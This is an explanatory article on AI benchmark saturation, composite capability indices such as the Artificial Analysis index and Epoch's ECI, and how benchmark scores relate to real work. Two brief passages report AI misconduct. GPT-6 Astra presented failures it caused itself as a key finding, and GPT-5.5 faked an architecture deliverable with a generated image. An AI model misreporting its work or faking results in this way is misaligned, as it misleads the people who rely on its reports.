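By late October the index had moved to a version called HLE-Diamond, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon led on it then. Three weeks later Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

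FrontierMath went through most of the cycle in about a year. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a Google model from 2025, set records of 29% on the three easier tiers and 10% on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a corrected version of the benchmark, with 295 problems in the easier tiers and 43 in Tier 4. Three months after its release, GPT-6 Astra missed only about one of the private Tier 4 problems. The corrections account for part of the rise since 2025, but only 12 Tier 4 problems needed correcting, so most of the rise must come from better models.

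Epoch AI now also has a benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems. Combining many tests into one index can also keep a measure useful after the individual tests saturate. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Epoch AI's combined index still separates the leading models.

### When saturation is good news

If a benchmark covers a well-defined task and measures it properly, scores clustered at the ceiling mean that models can do the task. For example, OpenAI tests whether a model can find the right one of eight similar passages in a very long text. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, up from 91.5% for its predecessor. This problem seems to be solved for texts of that length, so longer texts are now the more useful test. Astra scored 96.3% on texts of up to a million tokens.

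A ceiling score is weaker evidence of ability if the benchmark samples only part of a task. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which, like ExploitGym, tests skill at attacking known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that these flaws might have appeared in models' training data, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on the second version. Its predecessor scored 78.5% on the original and 5.5% on the second. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so memorization may not explain the whole drop. Either way, Astra's 100% on the original did not mean that it could exploit any flaw it was given.

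A low score on a test of a dangerous skill can support the argument that a model isn't capable enough to do serious harm. Saturation removes that evidence, and the test can't measure how far the models' ability exceeds its ceiling.

### What a saturated test can still show

The simplest remedy is to make the same items harder to solve, for example by removing access to tools. In Vellum's comparison of Anthropic models on Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5.1 led Opus 5 by 1.4 points with tools and by 4.3 points without them. If the test used all 2,500 questions, those leads are about one and three standard errors, respectively.

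Models with equal scores may also differ in cost. In September, Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra the same score, 53, on its index (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Gemini used more than twice as many output tokens per task as Astra, but a launch discount made it cheaper, at $1.99 per task compared with $3.26. Without the discount, Gemini would cost $3.98 per task.

Repeated runs can reveal differences in reliability. Suppose one model has a 98% chance of answering any item correctly and another has a 96% chance. They are 2 points apart on a single run, but if a tester credits only the items a model gets right in all ten of ten runs, they score 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% and 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66%. A model that always fails the same 4% of items would still score 96%, and its users could learn which kinds of items it fails, which they can't do when failures are unpredictable.

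OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what a program does without its source code, show both occasional and repeated failures. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so most of its failures were occasional. The benchmark is therefore saturated for Astra with four attempts, but not with one. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%, so it failed nearly a third of the tasks on all four attempts.

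Google DeepMind's benchmark Humanity's First Exam tests whether models answer simple questions consistently when a tester repeats or slightly changes them (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*).

An old test can also reveal a problem. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.2% on GPQA Diamond when Vals AI let another model answer the questions it refused, but 55.6% when refusals counted as failures. The drop comes from the model's safeguards, and it matters to a chemist who wants to use the model.

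The most ambitious approach is to study how models reach their correct answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations, tested this on past models as if their benchmarks had already saturated. The researchers grouped models by the half-year in which they were released, and treated an item as saturated if the three strongest models in a group all solved it. They then used each group to predict the ability of each model in the next group on the remaining, harder items. For the new models, their methods used only transcripts (full records of a model's work) of saturated items that the model had solved, so the predictions could not draw on the number of correct answers.

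The best method had a language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which came from the more capable model. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, its mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the earlier group. After taking square roots, the baseline's typical error was about 2.3 times as large. The baseline is easy to beat, however, since simply assuming that newer models are better than older ones would probably beat it too.

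Scoring transcripts one at a time, or using simple features such as their length, did not significantly beat the baseline overall. The pairwise method's advantage was significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in mathematics or science. The method relied partly on the models' written reasoning, and removing that reasoning made its errors three to four times larger in every field except mathematics. This could limit its use on commercial models, whose developers usually hide the reasoning. However, it still beat the baseline for all six closed models in a coding test with the reasoning removed.

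The method failed badly on the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the reasoning models' mathematical ability, with a mean squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for non-reasoning models from the same period. A safety evaluator who relied on those estimates would have missed the jump in ability.

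## Combining many scores into one number

An index can outlast the tests in it, but its builders have to decide how much a point on one test should count relative to a point on another. The scores don't determine these weights, and changing them can change which model ranks first.

### Averages, weights, ratings and abilities

A plain average of a model's scores gives a point the same weight on every test and at every score level, so a rise from 90% to 91% on an easy quiz counts as much as a rise from 10% to 11% on research problems. Averages are also only comparable if every model has taken every test. Otherwise, a developer could raise a model's average by leaving out a hard test.

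A weighted index lets its publisher count some tests more than others. Suppose model A scores 90 on a knowledge test and 40 on a coding test, while model B scores 70 and 58. With equal weights, A leads by 65 to 64. With 40% of the weight on knowledge and 60% on coding, B leads by 62.8 to 60. A leads only if the knowledge test has more than about 47% of the weight, and a reasonable person could choose a weight above or below that.

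Changing the scale can reverse the result again. Replacing each score p with its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), gives more credit for gains close to 0% or 100%. On that scale A's lead in knowledge is 1.35 and B's lead in coding is 0.73, so A wins even with the 40/60 weights.

Pairwise ratings start from contests. Two models do the same task, a person or a judge picks the better result, and a formula turns the wins and losses into one number per model. In the Bradley-Terry model, each competitor has a strength, and the odds that A beats B equal A's strength divided by B's. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, put the same idea on a logarithmic scale:

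P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R is a competitor's rating. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Claude Fable 5 at 1818 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 1638 on GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional tasks with frontier models as judges. A gap of 180 points means that Fable 5 should win 74% of the time.

The method assumes that one number per model accounts for all the results. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, then A should beat C about 76% of the time. If the judges prefer C to A, no set of ratings will fit all three results. A rating also reflects only how often a model wins, not by how much, so a model whose reports are always slightly better than its opponents' will outrank one whose reports are usually far better and occasionally worse.

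A latent-ability model uses benchmark scores to estimate abilities that nobody can observe directly. It gives each AI model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and finds the values that best reproduce the known scores. It assumes that a single ability, converted to scores by a curve of a known shape, accounts for an AI model's results on every test. This assumption lets the method compare AI models that took different tests.

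### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' index, from late October 2026, groups its nine tests into four categories, each with a quarter of the weight: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The table compares this version with v4.3, from September.

| Test | Scoring | Weight in v4.3 | Weight in v5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (long business projects) | Elo rating from pairwise comparisons | 15% | 15% |
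| AutomationBench-AA (business workflows) | Share of objectives met, zero after a guardrail violation | 5% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf (questions on long documents) | Share of tasks that meet every criterion | 10% | 5% |
| GDPval-AA (tasks from 44 occupations) | Elo rating from pairwise comparisons | 10% | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (mergeable code changes) | Software tests and a judge | – | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | Software tests | 10% | 10% |
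| SciCode (scientific programming) | Software tests | 10% | – |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research workflows) | Software tests | – | 15% |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | Answers checked by a grading server | 10% | 10%, hard subset of a new version |
| AA-Omniscience (factual recall) | Accuracy, and a low rate of false answers | 15% | 15% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answers checked by a judge | 10% | 10%, as HLE-Diamond |
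| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | Answers checked by a judge | 5% | – |

The two new tests took over 30% of the weight, mostly from tests that Artificial Analysis dropped. Tests with private questions or answers now carry 60%, up from 45% in v4.3 and 20% in June. Artificial Analysis (2026) says it made its recent changes mainly to rely more on private tests, which are harder for developers to game, and to replace saturated tests such as GPQA Diamond with harder, more realistic ones.

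A test's weight doesn't fully determine its influence, because models are further apart on some tests than on others. The Elo ratings on AA-Briefcase also need converting before they can join an average. According to Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of language-model designs, v5.0 uses

component score = (Elo − 500)/2000

and cuts off anything outside the range from 0 to 1. In September, GPT-6 Astra led its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by about 85 Elo points on AA-Briefcase. With this conversion, that lead is worth 0.64 points on the index. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 Astra led by 19.2 percentage points, worth 1.9 points on the index. So the test with 15% of the weight would contribute only a third as much to the gap between these two models as the test with 10%. A divisor of 1,000 would double the influence of AA-Briefcase without changing its official weight.

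Scoring rules also affect the total. Astra met 68.5% of the objectives on AutomationBench-AA but completed only 41.6% of the workflows in full. The index uses the share of objectives met. Using the share of workflows completed would lower Astra's total by 1.3 points, and the effect on other models would depend on how often they leave a workflow unfinished.

### Comparing scores across versions

In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 59. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on v4.3 of the index, where GPT-5.6 Sol scores 47. OpenAI's new model is therefore six points ahead of its old one on v4.3, but comparing its score with the July figure would make it look six points worse. GPT-5.6 Sol's 12-point drop came from harder tests and other changes to the index. Fable 5 dropped from 60 to 50, so its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol grew from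 one point to three.

Small revisions can change the ranking of the top models. On v4.2, published on 4 September, Claude Fable 5.1 led and GPT-6 Astra came second. For v4.3, Artificial Analysis upgraded one test and replaced another, which together carried 15% of the weight, and the two models tied at 53. Changing the grader can also affect scores. When the company switched some of its answer checks to a newer model in August, most scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

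Scores are therefore comparable only within a version. Tests that carried 54% of the weight in June are no longer in the index. Re-testing old models on the new version would solve this, but it is expensive, and few of them have v5.0 scores. In early November, 87 of the 110 models in Raschka's gallery had a page on the Artificial Analysis site, and only 15 had a v5.0 total.

The blogger datamager noticed that the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had fallen from 69 in August 2025 to 61 about a year later, even though OpenAI had moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. To get a scale that doesn't reset, datamager fitted a latent-ability model to Artificial Analysis' published results and froze each model's score. This prevents new benchmarks from changing old scores, but it also prevents later evidence from correcting them. Artificial Analysis now publishes a similar measure, the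 Progress Index. The company's *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate of general capability from item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many school and admissions tests. The Progress Index is better for following trends, while the Intelligence Index is for comparing current models.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, also relies on item response theory. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which Epoch AI developed with researchers from Google DeepMind. They begin with a simple idea. A model that is far too weak for a benchmark scores about 0%, a model that is far too strong scores about 100%, and in between the score rises roughly in line with ability. A smooth S-shaped curve has these properties:

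score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

On a benchmark with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 1, models with capabilities of 2, 3 and 4 have expected scores of σ(1) = 73%, σ(2) = 88% and σ(3) = 95%. The first one-unit increase in capability raises the score by 15 percentage points, the second by 7, and a third would raise it by about 3. Gains in benchmark scores can therefore shrink even when capability improves steadily.

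The same curve lets the method compare models that never took the same test. Suppose both tests below have a slope of 1.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 73% | – |
| Model Y | 88% | 50% |
| Model Z | – | 73% |

If the old test has a difficulty of 0, X has a capability of 1 and Y has a capability of 2. Y scores 50% on the new test, so that test's difficulty must be 2. Z's capability is one unit higher, at 3. Z is therefore two units more capable than X, and the formula predicts that Z would score 95% on the old test and X would score 27% on the new one.

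In this example, the comparison of X and Z depends entirely on Y. If Y had memorised some answers to the old test and would have scored only 73% without them, X and Y would be equally capable and Z's lead over X would halve. Real data include many models that link tests as Y does, so any one bad score has less effect. These links also make it possible to estimate each test's slope, which is steeper when the same models' scores are more spread out in log-odds.

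The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models have no error bars because their scores are fixed, and every other model's 90% interval describes its position relative to them.

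Slopes on this scale differ considerably. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI is better at separating models near its difficulty but saturates sooner.

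Before fitting the curve, Epoch AI adjusts for guessing and known faults. If g is the score from random guessing and c is the benchmark's ceiling, the adjustment amounts to

adjusted score = (raw score − g)/(c − g)

On a test with four options, correcting for guessing turns a raw score of 40% into (40 − 25)/75 = 20%. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives the original FrontierMath an error rate of 43% on its easier tiers, which puts the ceiling at 57%. Dividing by that ceiling turns a raw score of 40% into 70%. This works for FrontierMath because a correct solver can hardly ever match a wrong reference answer. On SWE-bench Verified, the same correction would inflate scores, because models have passed many of the tasks that auditors called broken.

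If a model has several scores on a benchmark, from different effort settings or providers, the index uses the highest. This is meant to estimate the upper end of what the model can do, which scores from a provider that cuts answers short don't measure. But the index may combine scores that no user could get in a single run. For example, Opus 5 did best on FrontierCode at medium effort and on ARC-AGI-2 at maximum effort.

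The current version covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI uses Bayesian statistics to fit all the capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels together, producing a range of plausible values for each. The noise model assumes that scores vary most around 50% and least near 0% and 100%. Converted to capability, however, the noise is largest near 0% and 100%, because a given change in score there corresponds to a larger change in capability. In the example with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 52% requires a capability increase of 0.08 units, while going from 95% to 97% requires 0.53. A nearly saturated benchmark therefore has little effect on a model's estimated capability, although nobody set its weight by hand.

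### What a unit of capability means

Epoch AI says that an ECI value means nothing by itself but that the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Any claim that AI progress is accelerating or slowing down depends on what a one-point rise means, which critics call the y-axis problem.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the equal steps come from the choice of curve. A small change of notation illustrates the point. Let K = e^C and H = e^D. With a slope of 1, the ECI formula becomes

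score = K/(K + H)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula for a contest between a model and a benchmark, and it fits the data exactly as well as the original. But the three models with capabilities of 2, 3 and 4 have strengths of about 7, 20 and 55, so progress that was steady on the first scale accelerates on the second. No benchmark score can show which scale is right, because both scales predict the same scores.

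The choice affects how progress looks. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A linear fit between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon explained 85% of the variation. Capability at the frontier had been growing by 0.55 units a year, which implies that time horizons grow 7.6-fold a year. The same progress therefore looks linear in the capability estimates and exponential in the time horizons.

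Lewis thinks the exponential chart leads to odd conclusions if taken literally. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, that one update would have been a bigger advance than everything in AI up to Opus 4.5. This is a good reason to doubt the time horizon as a measure of capability, but it doesn't show that the ECI's scale is right.

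Epoch AI concedes much of the objection, replying that other things people care about needn't be linear in ECI points. But it maintains that a change in the trend still indicates faster or slower progress, and the disagreement matters most on this point. Ho and colleagues looked for such a change and found that frontier capability grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards.

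Lewis suggests that the new benchmarks may have caused some of this. Many of the tests introduced since 2024 measure mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit the reasoning models released around the same time. By Lewis's estimate, these tests also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older tests. Steeper slopes alone wouldn't distort the result if every benchmark followed the same S-curve, because the fitted slopes would account for the faster rise in scores. But if the curves differ in shape, a change in the tests can appear in the fit as a change in the models. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

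Epoch AI also found the acceleration in a mathematics-only index and in time horizons, but not in WeirdML. This supports its case less than it seems to, because time horizons also put short and long tasks on one scale. Lewis argues that the long tasks probably have steeper slopes, so the same distortion could affect both measures. In Ho and colleagues' own simulations, their detection method raised a false alarm in 38% of histories with no acceleration, and they recommend it only for flagging cases that need a closer look.

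The order of the models is much more reliable than the distances between them. Lewis found that ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks alone, and any curve that rises with capability would produce a similar order. The index is good evidence that one model is generally stronger than another if their intervals are far apart, but weaker evidence that one release was twice as big an advance as another.

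### Missing and selected scores

Most models have scores on only a few of the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four in five of the possible scores were missing. Which tests a model was scored on would matter little if one ability explained every score, but it matters a lot for a model with uneven skills. A model with a capability of 4 in coding and 2 in mathematics will get an overall capability estimate near 4 if most of its scores come from coding tests.

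Scores are also not missing at random, because developers choose which results to publish and testers concentrate on models that already look strong. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may pick favourable results. To mitigate this, it runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself and takes scores for another 32 from independent leaderboards, which include good and bad results alike. The remaining 14 rely on developers' reports and are mostly older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, so selective reporting should affect the estimates for older models more than those for current ones.

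Epoch AI also includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90% after the adjustment for guessing and faults. This rule removes the least certain estimates, but it doesn't make the remaining scores a fair sample of a model's skills. It also doesn't correct for developers training toward the tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models are behind.

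The choice of benchmarks implicitly weights the combined score. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even with the same questions and answers. The current list has two parts of FrontierMath, two versions of ARC-AGI and two of OSWorld. A method that used results on individual questions would fix the splitting problem, but for many benchmarks only total scores are available. Ho and colleagues also think their estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models have scored well enough on them to show where the curve rises.

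### One ability or several

A single number can summarise a model only if scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together, and they do. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, with 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different ones. Ho and colleagues' formula, which gives each model a single ability score, explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on each benchmark with more than 25 results.

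Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for what a single number leaves out, using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then does the same with the variation that remains. The first component had positive weights on all the main benchmarks and accounted for about half the variation. The second, which was only borderline significant, favoured models that were good at long tasks with tools but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all Claude models, hence "Claudiness", and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

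Two explanations could account for the general component. Models may have one underlying ability, so that a developer who improves it improves everything. Or they may have many separate abilities, which developers all work on at once because customers want them all. Both would produce similar tables of scores, but a high index predicts a good result on an unfamiliar task if there is one ability, and little beyond the kinds of work developers have worked on if there are many. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models hadn't become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product.

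Correlations between benchmarks also rise when the scores span a long period because, as Epoch AI warns, models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged 5 to 15, since both grow with age, but hardly at all within a single school year. Model size can also raise the correlations. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed open models and concluded that the dominant factor in their scores seemed to be a proxy for size. When Kearns's statistical model accounted for size separately, that factor disappeared, and the remaining abilities predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than an earlier method that also used size. Developers seldom publish the sizes of frontier models, so outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis on those models.

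One general factor therefore explains much of why a 2026 model beats a 2023 model at nearly everything, but it explains less about the differences between two rivals from the same month. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on v4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, but Fable 5.1 did better on AA-Briefcase and SciCode, while Astra did better on AutomationBench-AA and Terminal-Bench 4.0 (59.1% to 52.0%). Scores can be more uneven within one model. Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 overall on v5.0, but Raschka calculates that it scores 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science. A specialised model may even get a low ECI while being very good in its own field.

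Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as the general one. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general score of 160. A buyer with a particular use in mind will learn more from such an index, but it draws on fewer tests and so is noisier.

Researchers have also extended the ECI formula to give each model four abilities, weighted differently for each benchmark. The four corresponded roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent and older question-answering tests. This version predicted scores the researchers had held back much better than a single ability did. But the scores alone didn't determine the four abilities, and repeated runs gave different answers until the researchers added assumptions, such as that each new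 release in a model family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of ten runs placed some older models and the human baselines differently. Estimating several abilities reliably would take many more models tested on the same benchmarks, including current models on the older ones.

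## From a score to real work

Even an index for a single field, such as coding, leaves out much of what a job involves. Suppose a company reads that a model solves 80% of the tasks in a coding benchmark and plans to let it handle customers' bug reports. The plan makes sense only if:

1. the benchmark's items resemble the bug reports,
2. its grader rewards what the company's programmers would reward,
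3. the model will have similar instructions, tools, time and money at work, and
4. success on 80% of tasks makes the model reliable enough on each one.

### How closely items resemble jobs

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well benchmark designers connect their tests to what they claim to measure. They used a keyword search to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 2,189, and a language model then screened out unsuitable ones. Experts checked the remaining 522 and kept 445 that each introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer answered 21 questions about the property the benchmark was supposed to measure and about its tasks, scoring and claims.

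Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% used only invented ones. Of the papers, 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, and only 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Bean and colleagues also describe how questions borrowed from other tests can mislead. AIME, a mathematics exam, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on those problems would not predict how it does with larger numbers.

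These shares are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it describes academic practice better than the benchmark tables companies now publish when they launch models.

Having professionals write the tasks helps, but it doesn't guarantee a fair sample of their work. Bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers wrote the tasks for the APEX-Agents benchmark, and the review process then used language models to make them harder. Epoch AI considers it unclear how far the tasks still represent actual work. Hard items can also exaggerate differences that matter little in practice. Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 on almost every benchmark in Anthropic's launch table, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the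 New Bazooka*, expects no appreciable difference between them for most everyday purposes. Computer-based items also leave out part of most jobs because, as Mollick (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, using a computer is only one of the many tasks most jobs involve.

### What maintainers would merge

METR (2026) compared SWE-bench Verified's grader with the human judgement it stands in for. Four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches to three Python projects. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

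The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs. The projects had merged all of these into their main code, but the maintainers accepted only 68% on review. METR used this figure to adjust for how strict and variable the reviews were. If maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%.

On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24.2 points lower than their automated test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on a little under 60% of tasks, and that maintainers would have merged their work on somewhat over 20%, or about a third after the adjustment. The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's error bars don't include. But even if the true figure were 55%, the gap would still be at least 15 points.

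Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions, which automated tests rarely check. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. Because some of the tests are too strict, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 tasks. Only one task had valid patches among them, and correcting for this made little difference.

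METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after reviewers comment on it. Better prompting might have fixed many of the problems, and newer models may also have narrowed the gap.

FrontierCode, which tests whether models can write mergeable changes, builds maintainers' standards into its grader. According to Cognition, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and defined what "mergeable" means for those projects. Hidden tests check whether the change works. Rubrics and other checks cover its style, the quality of its tests, and whether it stays within the task's scope. Cognition reports that the grader's false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. A grader could achieve that by being stricter,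 so the figure is hard to judge without the rate at which it rejects good patches. Epoch AI labels FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info".

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October 2026, which again grades whether a maintainer would merge the change. Two weeks later Anthropic reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the best score in its launch table. The older Opus 5 had solved 99.4% of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. The two benchmarks differ in difficulty as well as grading, so grading doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, a near-perfect score on one coding benchmark doesn't mean that a maintainer would accept nearly everything a model writes.

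### Freelance projects and office tasks

In autumn 2025, two groups published benchmarks based on paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 finished projects, most of them bought from freelancers. Each includes a client's brief, the input files and the professional's result. An AI agent gets the brief and the files. Three people compare its result with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's.

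*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the model's result with a professional's, without being told which was which.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
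|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the published results | 240 | 220, from a full set of 1,320 |
| Median time for a professional | 11.5 hours | 5 hours |
| Typical results | 3D models, videos, building plans, graphics | Reports, spreadsheets, slides |
| Question for the graders | Would a client accept this instead of the professional's work? | Which result is better? |
| Best score at release | 2.5% (Manus) | 47.6%, counting ties (Claude Opus 4.1) |
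| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 39.0% |

GPT-5's scores on the two benchmarks are 37 points apart, even though both compare it with professionals. Differences in the kind of work probably explain much of the gap. The Remote Labor Index contains a lot of visual and audio work, and many agents failed at it in basic ways. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of results, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

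Task length is a less certain explanation. Models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the Remote Labor Index. Models still could not do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This alone is weak evidence that the evaluations were reliable, because two people who each accepted 3% of results at random would also agree about 94% of the time. But the votes can't have been random, since a majority of three would then have accepted only about 0.3% of the results.

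The best automation rate rose to 15.8% with Fable 5 in mid-2026, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. That is equivalent to going from 6 projects to 99 in just over a year. The standard error on the latest score is about 3 points, so sampling error can't explain the rise, but better harnesses may explain some of it. For Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety provided a computer with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent reviewed each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision.

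The choice of grader could also affect the comparison. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, but the judge gave Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, while human evaluators gave it 8.3%. The judge couldn't operate professional software well enough to inspect the work. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 faked an attractive picture of a bathroom with an image generator, and only someone who opened the actual 3D model would notice that it was malformed. Anthropic's figure for Fable 5.1, 17.9%, is close to the 15.8% that human evaluators gave Fable 5, which suggests that Anthropic's results are on roughly the same scale as the earlier results.

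Neither benchmark covers a whole job. The Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring, project management and other work that requires dealing with clients or colleagues. GDPval leaves out communication between people and tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge.

### Instructions, time and money

GDPval's prompts give the model all the context it needs, which real requests often don't. To measure the effect of missing context, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened prompts and struggled to work out the missing context.

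Limits on time and money can also differ between a test and a job. O'Shei (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable 5.2 took more than four minutes to start answering in Artificial Analysis' tests. That is fine for reviewing legal documents overnight but not for talking to a customer. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the median project had cost $200 when a human did it. If the model used its whole budget, a client would save only $50 on the median project, even if the result was acceptable.

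### Average success and reliability

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on their institute's regular work against the standards it sets for staff. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A mistake like that can ruin a report that meets most of its other requirements. Hong found that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra still fell short a month later. Fable 5.1 was already good enough at making basic charts for the institute to automate part of that task.

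The need to check a model's work limits how much time it can save. In GDPval, a professional took an average of 404 minutes to do a task (H) and 109 minutes to review a model's result (R). Suppose that the professional tries the model once and redoes the task if the result is worse than their own. If M is the model's time and w is its win rate, then

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

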